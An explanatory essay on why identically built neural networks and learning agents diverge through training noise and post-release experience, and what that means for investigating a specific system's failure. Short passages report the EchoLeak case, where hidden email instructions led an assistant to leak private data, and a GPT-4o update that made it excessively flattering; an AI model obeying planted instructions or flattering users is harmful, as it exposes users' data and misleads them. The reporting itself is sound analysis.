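# Why identically built learning systems end up different inside, and what that means for explaining a failure

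## Learned state, and what an investigator wants to know about it

A learning system is a computer program whose behaviour depends largely on numbers that the program adjusted while processing examples, and only partly on instructions that a programmer wrote. The most common kind today is the neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations in which these numbers, called weights or parameters, determine the output for each input.

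Two such systems can start with the same software and weights and still end up with different weights, because learning amplifies small differences in computation, in the order of the data or in later experience. This matters most in post-incident analysis, the investigation of what a system did and why after a harmful or unexpected event. Investigators of a machine failure would normally examine the design and a second machine of the same make. If the second machine has different weights, it is not obvious how much they can learn from it about the first.

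### Written code and learned weights

An engineer who receives a fault report for ordinary software tries to reproduce the fault, then steps through the code to find the faulty line. This works because processors are mostly deterministic, meaning that the same instructions on the same data give the same result. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes a debugging tool, built for the browser maker Mozilla, that relies on this. The tool records every input to a running program and every chance event inside it, such as the moment at which the computer switches from one task to another, and then runs the program again from the recording. If the recording is complete, the program's memory during the replay matches the original run.

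Even here, developers cannot always repeat a fault. Rahman, Khomh and Castelluccio (2021), in *Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?*, quote an earlier estimate that developers may be unable to reproduce about 17% of reported bugs. They studied 576 such reports from the Firefox browser and the Eclipse programming tool and found eleven contributing factors, some as simple as a report that leaves out the steps. Faults are even harder to repeat in programs that run many tasks in parallel. *Distributed Order Recording Techniques for Efficient Record-and-Replay of Multi-threaded Programs* (2026) describes a scientific software team that gave up on a bug that appeared about once in 30 runs, after several months of work spread over a year and a half.

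Ordinary software and learning systems differ less in whether a fault can be repeated than in what the engineer finds once it has recurred. In written code, the engineer finds a line that somebody wrote or the absence of one that somebody forgot. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that an ordinary program does something because a human specifically programmed it to. He reports that his colleagues describe their own systems as "grown more than they are built", and that a look inside shows matrices of billions of numbers. Matthias drew the same contrast for much smaller networks in *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 article on who should answer for the acts of learning machines. A network contains no list of what it has learned, and Matthias held that its makers can only apply test inputs and watch the outputs. He also held that people can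 always identify, isolate and fix the errors in hand-written programs, but the abandoned bug above shows that this claim is too strong.

Most of a learning system's source code describes how to train and run the network. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues observe in *Machine behaviour*, a 2019 review in *Nature*, that this code can be simple while the result of running it is very complex. Faults in the training set-up are also difficult to reproduce. *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs* (2024) cites an earlier investigation in which only 3% of the bugs examined were reproducible, and points to their dependence on data, hardware and software libraries. Those bugs include dataset errors and wrong settings, which are mistakes that people made and can in principle identify, whereas a harmful behaviour encoded in the weights may involve no such mistake.

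### One training step

Training usually starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time. In its simplest form, one step is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t); batch t)

Here θ(t) stands for all the weights after t steps. The batch is the small group of examples the program uses in one step. The loss L measures how far the network's outputs on the batch are from the desired ones. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased. The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. At each step, the program computes the outputs, the loss and the gradient, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It then repeats this with the next batch. A training run is this whole process from start to finish, and it produces one set of weights.

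A network with a single weight w shows how much the details matter. Its output for an input x is wx, the wanted output is y, and the loss is (wx − y)², so the gradient is 2x(wx − y). The network starts at w = 2 with η = 0.1 and trains on two examples, (x = 1, y = 3) and (x = 2, y = 2).

- With the examples in that order, the first step moves w from 2 to 2.2 and the second moves it to 1.24.
- In the reverse order, the first step moves w from 2 to 1.2 and the second moves it to 1.56.

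Both cases use the same code, starting weight and data. They differ only in data order, the sequence in which the examples reach the program. The order matters because each gradient depends on the weights produced by earlier steps, so any small difference at one step enters the calculation of the next.

In practice, a program shuffles its examples, and it uses a formula that produces random-looking numbers to set both the shuffle and the starting weights. The seed is the number that starts the formula. Two runs with the same seed get the same starting weights and the same shuffle. *The challenge of reproducible ML* (2021) lists the seed as one of seven factors that can make results vary, alongside the model definition, software versions, the way the program divides work among parallel threads, the runtime, the hardware and the data. Results can still vary when the code, inputs and seed are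 the same, for instance because parallel threads add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. This remaining variation is called nondeterminism.

In most training programs, the part that applies each step, called the optimiser, also refines the formula above. It keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to choose the direction and size of the next step. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two such averages for every weight. Two systems with equal weights but different averages will therefore generally take different next steps on the same batch.

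A system's trained state is everything that learning has changed in it, which means the weights and, if the system has them, the optimiser values and stored memories. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the trained state at one moment. Developers usually leave the optimiser values out of files they release only for running the system, not for training it further.

### Three senses of "instance"

People loosely say that "the same AI" is running in two places. An instance is one of several systems that began from the same software, and the word "instance" covers three different situations.

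The simplest case is a set of copies of one frozen file. A company that offers a language model to the public loads the same finished weights onto many servers, and user input doesn't change them. The copies can still behave differently, and not only because users ask different things. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, note that a replay may depend on the model version, the settings, the random seed at the time of use, the documents the system retrieved and the state of its tools. All of these except the model version lie outside the weights. An investigator with the right file can therefore use any copy in place of the one that failed, provided the other conditions are on record.

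If a developer runs the same training code on the same data twice, each run produces its own weights. The two resulting models may have the same name and score about the same on tests.

Some systems start as copies of one file, but each keeps training after release on what it encounters in use. Matthias describes a program that controls sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower. If floor 34 hosts a week-long conference, the program should learn to leave idle lifts waiting there, and should unlearn this the week after. The same program in another building would have learned from different traffic. Matthias points out that such systems no longer have a training phase that ends before use begins.

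Divergence is the growth of differences between instances that began alike, and it can appear in their weights, behaviour or inner workings. Weights can diverge only between separate training runs or between copies that keep learning. Copies of a frozen file keep identical weights, though if each is attached to its own growing store of memories, those memories will differ.

### Three questions inside "why did it fail?"

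An investigator who asks why a system failed may want any of three things:

1. What happened? This asks for the sequence of inputs, outputs and actions, and for the circumstances around them.
2. What internal process turned this input into this output?
3. How did the system come to have that process?

Several fields make the same division. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect an investigator to establish what happened, explain the system's behaviour, and find the component or supplier that contributed to the outcome. Rahwan and colleagues take this division from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, who distinguished the mechanism that produces a behaviour from the development through which an individual acquires it. A full account of a bird's song, for example, has to explain both how the bird learned the song and how it produces the song now.

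In real cases, people can sometimes answer one of these questions but not another. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot that meant hidden instructions in an email could lead the assistant to reveal private data. The public advisories describe what happened, which answers the first question, but omit the details needed to pinpoint how and why the assistant complied. The paper also discusses a case that concerns the third question. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI knew exactly which changes it had made to the training, but could only suggest that changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination.

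The second question is harder to answer than it looks. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into system factors (design and training), contextual factors (the task, tools and information at hand) and "cognitive errors", such as a failure to attend to an input. They use "cognitive error" to mean an observable flaw in behaviour, which implies nothing about a human-like mind. Writing "the system overlooked the warning" in a report therefore describes the event in more detail, but does not identify the process inside the network that led from the warning to the action. For that, an investigator needs something like the internal activations, which are the numbers a network computes on its way from input to output. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, lists these last among its kinds of evidence, after logs, outputs and intermediate decisions.

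The insurance proposal also treats aviation as the standard, because air accident investigators study the maintenance schedules, training protocols and communication failures behind the immediate technical fault. Such findings can be more useful for prevention than anything found inside the machine. However, they concern organisations, so they don't answer the three questions above, which are about the system.

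### Two warehouse robots

This report uses one imaginary case throughout. A manufacturer ships two warehouse robots, A and B. Each has a neural network that turns camera images and distance readings into speed and steering commands. The robots are bit-identical when shipped, meaning that every binary digit of their software and network weights is the same. Each then keeps learning from its own driving, A at one site and B at another. Some months later, robot A fails to stop for a person in an aisle.

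The investigators have the source code, the factory image (an exact copy of the software and weights the robots shipped with) and robot B. They have robot A's weights from the moment of the failure only if somebody saved them.

Matthias imagined a similar accident, in which a robot pet learns by trial and error that galloping, which no programmer wrote into it, prolongs its battery life, and later runs into a small child. He used the case to ask who is to blame. The question here is who can find out what happened inside the robot.

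For robot A, the first of the three questions is whether the camera registered the person and what command the network issued. The second is what happened in the network between that image and that command. The third is which months of driving, or which part of the factory training, made the network work this way.

### The argument

The worry that such an inquiry must fail is not new. After a fatal crash in Florida in which a Tesla using its Autopilot driving system hit a truck, MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* warned that failures of learned systems can be difficult to explain. The article was milder than its headline, calling it hard, "though not impossible", to know which feature of an image had led to an error. A stronger version of the worry rests on the divergence between identically built systems.

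1. Learning systems that begin identical come apart, during training or through later experience.
2. The differences matter. They alter what the systems do or how they do it, so the source code and a sister system cannot stand in for the one that failed.
3. Nobody can re-create the failed system's trained state by training again.
4. Often nobody has kept that state.
5. Where somebody has kept it, an examination of its internals yields no single reason for the failure.
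6. Nobody can trace the origin of the failure in the training history.

Therefore, the argument concludes, investigators cannot find the internal reason why this particular system failed on this particular occasion.

The first four premises concern access to robot A's learned state. If robot B and the factory image are poor substitutes for robot A, and a new round of training would produce yet another robot, then access depends on whether A's own weights survive. The fourth premise claims only that the state is often lost, so the four together apply only to cases where it is lost.

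The fifth premise must support the argument in the remaining cases, and it does not depend on divergence. If nobody can read a reason out of a network's internals, a frozen model with a thousand perfect copies is as inexplicable as robot A. The sixth premise concerns how the system acquired the process behind its failure, so investigators could still identify that process even if the premise were true. None of the six premises affects the first question, which is what robot A did. Investigators may be able to establish that from a site camera and a log of motor commands, whatever has happened to the robot's weights.

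## How identical systems come apart during training

The first premise of the argument is that learning systems that start identical become different. This can happen during training, but only if something creates a small difference between two runs and training then enlarges it. If two runs match in every bit, there is no difference to enlarge. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) confirmed that pairs of networks trained with the same seeds and strictly repeatable arithmetic came out exactly the same.

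Robots A and B got their factory weights from the same training run, so none of the causes described in this section made them differ before they shipped. Those causes would matter if the manufacturer repeated the factory training and expected to get the same robot.

### Where the first difference comes from

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the usual sources of variation between runs:

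- Starting weights.
- Data order, which often changes with every pass through the examples.
- Data augmentation, in which the program randomly alters each example, for instance by flipping or cropping a photograph, to get more variety out of the same data.
- Dropout, in which the program switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at each step, so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them.
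- Low-level arithmetic, because the software libraries that do the calculations can return slightly different results for the same numbers.

The seed also fixes the random choices in augmentation and dropout, but it doesn't make the arithmetic repeatable. A developer's only control over the arithmetic is the choice between a fast mode, whose results vary between runs, and a slower mode, whose results are the same each time.

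The arithmetic varies because computers round. A standard 32-bit number holds 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 100 million, the numbers that this format can represent lie 8 apart, so 100,000,001 does not exist in it and becomes 100,000,000. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions:

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

Both lines combine the same three numbers. Rounding removes the 1 if the program adds it to 10⁸, but not if the two large numbers cancel first. Sums in real training are rarely this extreme, and changing the order usually affects only the last digits.

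Most developers train on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum among thousands of parallel threads and then combine the partial sums. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) names several ways the order of addition can change. Some programs use atomic operations, which let each thread add its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on timing. Others automatically select one of several algorithms for the same calculation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) adds that a single device typically gets the same result each time it multiplies the same matrices, but that nothing makes two GPU designs add in the same order. Settings that force repeatable operations on one type of GPU therefore do not remove differences between types. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*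 (2024), models trained on two types of GPU can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions.

Each of these errors is tiny. Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one operation. But training is iterative, and *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) points out that such errors accumulate in iterative algorithms.

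### A change of one binary digit

Summers and Dinneen compared the sources by training a 14-layer image network, ResNet-14, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each source, they trained 100 networks, varying that source and holding the others fixed. Every network trained for 500 epochs (passes through the training data) and reached about 90% accuracy on test images. The table gives the standard deviation of that accuracy, which measures how much it varied among the 100 networks.

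| What differed between the 100 runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 |
| Data order | 0.25 |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 |
| Low-level arithmetic | 0.22 |
| All of these together | 0.26 |
| One binary digit of one starting weight | 0.21 |

New starting weights change almost every number in the network, while differences in low-level arithmetic change only the last digits of some. But both produce about the same scatter, given an uncertainty of 0.01 to 0.02 on each figure.

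The bottom row of the table suggests why. Summers and Dinneen trained two networks under identical conditions, except that they changed a single weight in the second network's first layer by the smallest step the 32-bit format allows. Such a step could take a weight from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks' accuracies were 25.74% and 25.56% after one epoch, 33.45% and 31.12% after two, and 41.27% and 30.85% after three. Both finished training at about 90%.

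The ten-point gap is weak evidence because it comes from one pair of networks at a stage when accuracy is changing fast. The 100 runs in the bottom row, each with a different randomly chosen digit changed, are better evidence. Those networks finished with nearly equal accuracy, yet any two of them classified about a tenth of the test images differently.

The pattern also held in a small language model, where changing one digit produced as much scatter as new starting weights or a new seed for dropout and similar random operations. It held too for an 18-layer network on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, though with only 20 runs per condition. On MNIST, an easy task of recognising handwritten digits, the one-digit change produced less scatter than all the sources together (0.035 points against 0.046). Summers and Dinneen conclude that any source that alters the weights at all produces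 at least as much variation as changing a single digit. In networks like these, making the first difference smaller therefore does very little to reduce the variation unless the difference is removed entirely.

### When a training step enlarges a difference

By contrast, two copies of the single-weight network from the previous section become more alike during training. If their weights differ by d, then after one step on an example with input x they differ by d(1 − 2ηx²). With η = 0.1, the example x = 1 multiplies the difference by 0.8 and the example x = 2 multiplies it by 0.2. Each pass through both examples reduces the difference to 16% of its previous size, so the copies soon become almost identical.

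That network is a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. The loss of such a model is convex, or bowl-shaped, and with a suitable learning rate two nearby copies both move towards the bottom. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 linear models on CIFAR-10 with one digit changed in each, and no two of them classified any test image differently. When they added one hidden layer, a layer of units between input and output, the standard deviation of accuracy rose from zero to 0.28 points, or to 0.14 for a different type of layer. Linear models don't amplify small differences in this way, but they still vary if the other sources of variation stay active. With all the sources switched on, the standard deviation was 0.10 points, presumably because fresh shuffles and crops kept moving the weights until the end of training.

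A network with only two weights can show how a small initial difference grows during training. Suppose its output is abx, its only training example has x = 1 and a target output of 1, and the learning rate η is 0.1. One copy starts with both weights at 0.001 and another with both at −0.001. Near zero, each step multiplies the weights by about 1.2. The first copy settles at a = b = 1 and the second at a = b = −1, so the gap in each weight grows from 0.002 to 2. If the copies had started a thousand times closer together, the gap would have taken longer to grow but would still have reached 2. This is a simple analogue of Summers and Dinneen's finding that the size of the first difference had little effect on the final scatter. Both copies compute the same output, since 1 × 1 = (−1) × (−1), so a large difference in weights need not mean a difference in behaviour.

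Kwok and colleagues give the general rule. If δ(t) is a small difference between the weights of two copies after t steps, and both train on the same batch, then

δ(t+1) ≈ (I − ηH)δ(t)

where I leaves δ unchanged and H, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves around the current weights. In a direction with curvature h, the step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh. The difference shrinks if ηh lies between 0 and 2. It grows if the curvature is negative, as on the top of a ridge, or so steep that each step overshoots the valley and lands further up the other side. In the one-weight network h is 2x², which is always positive here, whereas in the two-weight network it is −2 near zero in the direction that separates the copies. A deep network has both kinds of direction, and they change as the weights change.

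### Perturbing one of two copies

Summers and Dinneen changed their single digit only at the start of training. Kwok and colleagues wanted to know how sensitive training is at each later moment, and how large a change it takes to separate two networks. They used a procedure that they call spawn-and-perturb:

1. Choose a starting state, which can be random weights or the weights of a network already trained on something else.
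2. Train the network for t steps.
3. Make two copies, and add a random change of a chosen size to the weights of one.
4. Train both copies to the end with the same data order, the same augmentation and repeatable arithmetic.
5. Measure how different the finished networks are.

Since both copies go through the same random choices in step 4, any difference at the end comes from the one change in step 3.

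One measure of that difference is the distance between the two sets of weights, the square root of the sum of all squared differences. As the two-weight example shows, this can be large between networks that do the same thing. Kwok and colleagues therefore also use the loss barrier, which shows whether the loss rises on the straight line between the two networks:

B = max over α from 0 to 1 of [ ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′) ]

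Here θ and θ′ are the two finished sets of weights, and ℓ is the loss on the training data. α sets the mixture, so α = 0.5 averages each weight of one network with the corresponding weight of the other. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss of a mixture exceeds the loss expected from the two original networks. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the worst mixture has a loss of 1.6, the barrier is 1.5. In practice, Kwok and colleagues checked eleven evenly spaced values of α. They take a barrier of zero to mean that both networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss, and a positive barrier to mean that a ridge of higher loss separates them.

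A barrier can also appear between networks that behave identically. In the two-weight example, both weights are zero halfway between the copies and the loss is 1, so the barrier is 1. Large networks have many equivalences of this kind, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves the output unchanged. Kwok and colleagues searched for reorderings of the units that would align the two networks, but the barriers did not fall. They also found that internal activity near the output differed more between networks with higher barriers. They argue from this that the networks really had learned different functions, but grant that a better search might find a reordering that theirs missed.

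In the main experiment, a 20-layer network learned CIFAR-10 from random weights. At the start of training, changing the weights by 0.01% of their starting scale reliably produced large barriers, and changing just one weight by a similarly small amount was enough. The same changes made 0.5% of the way through training produced much lower barriers. At the halfway point, only changes of about 10% of the starting scale produced any barrier. Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start and using a wider, shallower network each reduced the early sensitivity. Together they reduced it further but did not remove it.

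Many systems train from random weights only once. Developers then continue training the network on another task, which they call fine-tuning. The warehouse robots also continued from trained weights. Kwok and colleagues pre-trained a 50-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a set with a hundred classes, and then fine-tuned two copies on CIFAR-10. After long pre-training, initial changes of up to 1% of the starting scale led to no measurable barrier, so the copies stayed in the same basin. Their weights still moved apart within it. The final distance between the copies was about 39 when the initial change was 0.001% of the starting scale, and about 40 when the change was a thousand times larger.

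Results for language models were less regular. Kwok and colleagues compared versions of Google's BERT pre-trained for 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the fine-tuning tasks, judging whether a sentence answers a question and whether one sentence follows from another, the version with the most pre-training had the highest barriers. OLMo, a model with about a billion weights, also became less stable with longer pre-training when it was fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. Kwok and colleagues suspect that the models became brittle because they had fitted their original data too closely, but the team did not test this. They also averaged each fine-tuning result over only two runs. The safest conclusion is that trained weights often protect against small disturbances, and that anyone relying on this protection should measure it for the system in question.

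### How fast the gap grows

Kwok and colleagues tracked the 20-layer network through training and found that neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially, although the phrase "butterfly effect" suggests such growth. In exponential growth, a difference multiplies by the same factor repeatedly, which would happen under the rule above if the factor 1 − ηh stayed above 1 in the direction of the difference. The curves for small and large initial changes were also nearly indistinguishable. This suggests that tiny differences catch up with large ones early on, and then all grow at a similar, slower pace. Kwok and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

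Training can be sensitive to its starting point even when small differences don't grow exponentially. The usual measure of exponential growth, the Lyapunov exponent, describes the average growth of infinitely small differences over infinite time. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that this measure can miss rapid growth of finite differences in finite time. It proposes a weaker criterion, that small changes in the starting state may eventually lead to significantly different behaviour. Kwok and colleagues' results meet this criterion.

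The learning rate affects how much training amplifies small differences. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) describes a small image network whose final weights varied smoothly with the learning rate at low rates and erratically at high ones. But low rates also slow learning. In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), networks learned fastest at a rate where nearly all starting points were sensitive to small changes. Summers and Dinneen tried rates down to a quarter of their original one and found no reduction in scatter, perhaps because all the rates they tried were high enough to cause this sensitivity.

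Greater numerical precision may not help either. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, studied a network with four weights and no randomness in its training. They mapped which starting weights led to which outcome and found the outcomes interleaved at every scale they examined. They call this pattern riddled, meaning that arbitrarily close to a starting point that leads to one outcome, there are others that lead to a different one. If ε is the uncertainty in the starting weights, the chance that two runs end differently is proportional to ε^φ, and they measured φ at about 0.08. Halving that chance would require knowing the starting weights almost 6,000 times more precisely.

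Ly and Gong then trained a 12-layer image network on data with half the labels corrupted. In this network, φ was indistinguishable from zero over ten orders of magnitude. This held even on an ordinary processor with fully repeatable arithmetic, which rules out accumulated rounding noise as the cause. They report similar patterns in networks trained on clean data. They present riddling as a candidate explanation for the deep networks, because they could check its theoretical conditions only in the four-weight network. If they are right, a close copy of the starting conditions is little better than a rough one, and only an exact copy guarantees the same result.

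### Early noise and late noise

Summers and Dinneen also tested whether models are unusually sensitive to variation at the beginning of training. They trained 100 models identically up to a chosen epoch, then let one source of variation act until the end. When it began after 50 of the 500 epochs, the final accuracies varied almost as much as when it acted from the start, and starting it later reduced the spread only gradually. They concluded that the beginning is not particularly sensitive. This seems to contradict Kwok and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell sharply within the first 0.5% of training.

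Part of the explanation is that Summers and Dinneen let the noise continue, so each step after the onset disturbed the models again and gave them another chance to separate. Kwok and colleagues disturbed one copy once and then kept everything equal. When they compared the two methods with disturbances matched in size, a single disturbance produced lower barriers than continuing noise.

This cannot be the whole explanation. Kwok and colleagues cite earlier experiments that also used continuing noise but measured barriers, and those too found that networks became stable after the first few epochs. The choice of measure also matters, because Summers and Dinneen measured the scatter of accuracy, and two networks at different points in the same basin can have slightly different accuracies. The fine-tuned image networks, for example, had a barrier of zero between them even though their weights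 were about 39 apart.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Kwok and colleagues' experiments suggest that, for image networks trained from random weights, the earliest steps largely determine which basin a run ends in, while Summers and Dinneen's suggest that continuing noise can still change the exact final network much later. Ordinary training has noise until the last step, so a developer who reproduced the first epochs perfectly and then let the noise return would still end up with different weights.

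### How much of the start survives

Amplification makes the finished network depend on tiny details of its random starting weights, but some properties of those weights may not matter. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested one property, the weights' overall scale, in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*. They trained 9-layer image networks on CIFAR-10 from 25 scales, with ten seeds for each, and compared the average accuracies.

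With the basic training step from the previous section and a low learning rate, average test accuracy ranged from about 85% at the smallest scale to under 59% at the largest, a spread of 26.5 points. All the networks still fitted their training data almost perfectly. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely changed the spread. With the optimiser Adam and two others that also adapt their steps, the spread was only 4.0 to 4.7 points. It fell to 0.0 under a standard recipe that combined a high learning rate, augmentation and weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step.

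Das and colleagues studied only one kind of network on one dataset. They also averaged over seeds, so their measure cannot show whether two individual networks differ. Summers and Dinneen used a similar training recipe and found that their networks did differ. Training can therefore remove the effect of the starting scale on average accuracy and still produce a different network each time.

Some traces of the individual seed may survive as well. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random text to an untrained transformer with 1.2 billion weights and recorded which token (a word or piece of a word) it predicted next, from a vocabulary of about 50,000. With one seed, the network predicted the same token for about 6% of the longest inputs, and with another seed it predicted a different token for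 about 10% of them. The preference was far weaker in a smaller network of another design.

Li and colleagues report that these biases persist through extensive training and can be used to tell apart models that differ only in their starting weights. An investigator might use the biases to check which seed a model came from, but probably not which of several runs from that seed produced it, since all of those runs began with the same bias.

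## How identical systems come apart through experience after release

The first premise of the argument also covers robots A and B, which diverged through later experience. They would have diverged even if rounding errors played no part and every calculation were repeatable, because their cameras record different images at different sites.

### Where experience is stored

Experience can change a released system through its weights, through a store of memories, or through the temporary context of one session.

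Each robot keeps changing its weights through the training steps described earlier, using its own recordings as the batches. The effect of a drive lasts until later steps alter the same weights again. Until then, the drive can influence anything the network does, including its response to situations that look nothing like it.

Many products built on language models keep the weights fixed and save experience as text, such as notes about the user or records of past tasks. When a new request arrives, the program searches the saved text and adds the most relevant entries to the model's input, a step called retrieval. An entry can affect the model's responses for as long as it is saved, but only when the program retrieves it.

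The context is everything the model receives as input during one session, such as the conversation so far, open documents and tool results. It can greatly change the model's answers, but the next session starts without it. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of working memory short-term, and distinguishes it from long-term memory, where a system keeps past experience.

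A session leaves the system unchanged only if nothing copies its content into the store or the weights. According to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, such copying is on by default for personal accounts, but a user can prevent it by opening an incognito chat. On business accounts, Anthropic keeps even incognito chats for at least 30 days, so a record of a conversation may exist even if the conversation had no lasting effect on the system.

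### Products that learn from their users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates the weights of some of its models several times a day. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the process for Composer, a model that writes and edits software. The abbreviation RL stands for reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes outputs more likely if they earn a high score, called the reward. Each cycle has these steps:

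1. Collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. Convert the users' responses into rewards.
3. Adjust all the weights accordingly.
4. Run the new version through a set of tests to check that it has not become significantly worse.
5. Release it to users.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. The post is undated, but a course on the data science site Daily Dose of DS dates it to March 2026.

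Cursor first used this method on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. They release so often because their training formula needs examples from the model they are adjusting, and after each update the existing examples come from the previous one.

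Claude is an example of a system that learns through stored memories. According to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude now adds topics to its memory during a chat, whereas it previously summarised conversations after they ended. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude takes this into account in the next conversation. An older version of the feature, for large organisations, updates its summary every 24 hours. ChatGPT has a similar feature, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail among its possible sources. Two people who use the same model can therefore get different answers to the same question because of what each has told it before.

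An experiment with simulated people suggests how strong the effect of memory can be. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a social network of 50 agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions. All the agents ran on one model with fixed weights. Each had a fixed, written personality description and a memory that it wrote itself. The researchers then gave agents each other's memories and tested them with a set of personality measures. Across twenty pairs, a new memory moved an agent about 60% of the way towards the memory's original owner. Replacing the personality description had a slightly smaller effect. Every pair included the same strongly authoritarian character, so the figure may be different for less extreme characters.

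The team also ran the whole network ten times from identical starting conditions. Of 37 measures of the network and its agents' behaviour, 32 were stable across the runs. In every run, most pairs of agents stopped talking and a few kept up long exchanges. Some pairs recurred across runs more often than chance would explain, but others did not. A repeat run therefore showed the general pattern well but was less reliable for predicting what a particular agent would do.

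### The feedback loop

In ordinary training, the next batch comes from a fixed collection of examples, whatever the network has learned so far. A system that learns in use partly determines its own data. In simplified form, Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, describes this with two rules:

z(t) is drawn from K(θ(t))

θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), z(t))

Here θ(t) is the trained state at step t, and z(t) is what the system does and observes next. K gives the probability of each possible interaction, and U is the learning rule. Because K depends on θ, each observation changes both the state and the data the system collects afterwards. This makes it harder to trace a behaviour back to particular training examples.

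Suppose robot A's wheels slip once near the loading dock, and training makes the robot less likely to take that route. It then records fewer images of the dock, where most people walk, and gets less practice at stopping for people. Robot B never slipped and drives past the dock every day. After a few months, the two robots may differ in how well they respond to people, although the slip had nothing to do with people.

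Cursor's developers found a loop of this kind in Composer. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, but it received no penalty for code it did not write, so training favoured asking the user a question over attempting a risky edit. Each new version made fewer edits, and Jackson and colleagues say the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had not noticed and changed the reward.

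Stored memories can produce the same effect. Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, agents tended to produce a similar output, whether or not the stored output was correct. If the agent then saved a wrong output, the error could spread to later tasks. They tested this with an agent that answers questions about patient records and starts with 100 stored examples. With that memory fixed, it answered 16.9% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 13.0% when it saved every answer and rose to 38.9% when it saved only answers that matched the known correct ones. A driving agent showed the same pattern, but an agent that classified network attacks changed little. These versions followed different rules for saving, so they were not identical systems, but the results show that saving and reusing outputs can reinforce both errors and successes.

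### A learner that gets stuck

A very simple learner shows how early chance can have a permanent effect. On each try it chooses between option A, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and option B, which gives the same reward with probability 0.5. Otherwise it gets nothing. The learner doesn't know these probabilities. It tries each option once, then always picks the one with the higher average reward so far.

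| First try of A | First try of B | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | B for good |
| Succeeds | Fails | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | A for good |
| Fails | Fails | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | Whichever option succeeds first, for good |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | Either option can win |

In the top row, A's average is 0 and B's is 1. Later failures will lower B's average, but its one success keeps that average above 0 forever. The learner therefore never tries A again, and A's average stays at 0. As a result, at least one in five of these learners settles permanently on the worse option.

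The true share is higher. If both options fail at first and the learner breaks ties with a fair coin, B is the first to succeed in 5 out of 11 cases, which adds 9 percentage points. Some learners in the bottom row also end up with B.

Suppose a manufacturer ships a thousand of these learners. An investigator can work out from the code that at least 200 or so can be expected to get stuck on B, but not which ones. Examining a sister system won't show whether a particular learner is stuck, since the sister may have had better luck on its first two tries. The investigator needs that learner's own two averages, if they still exist.

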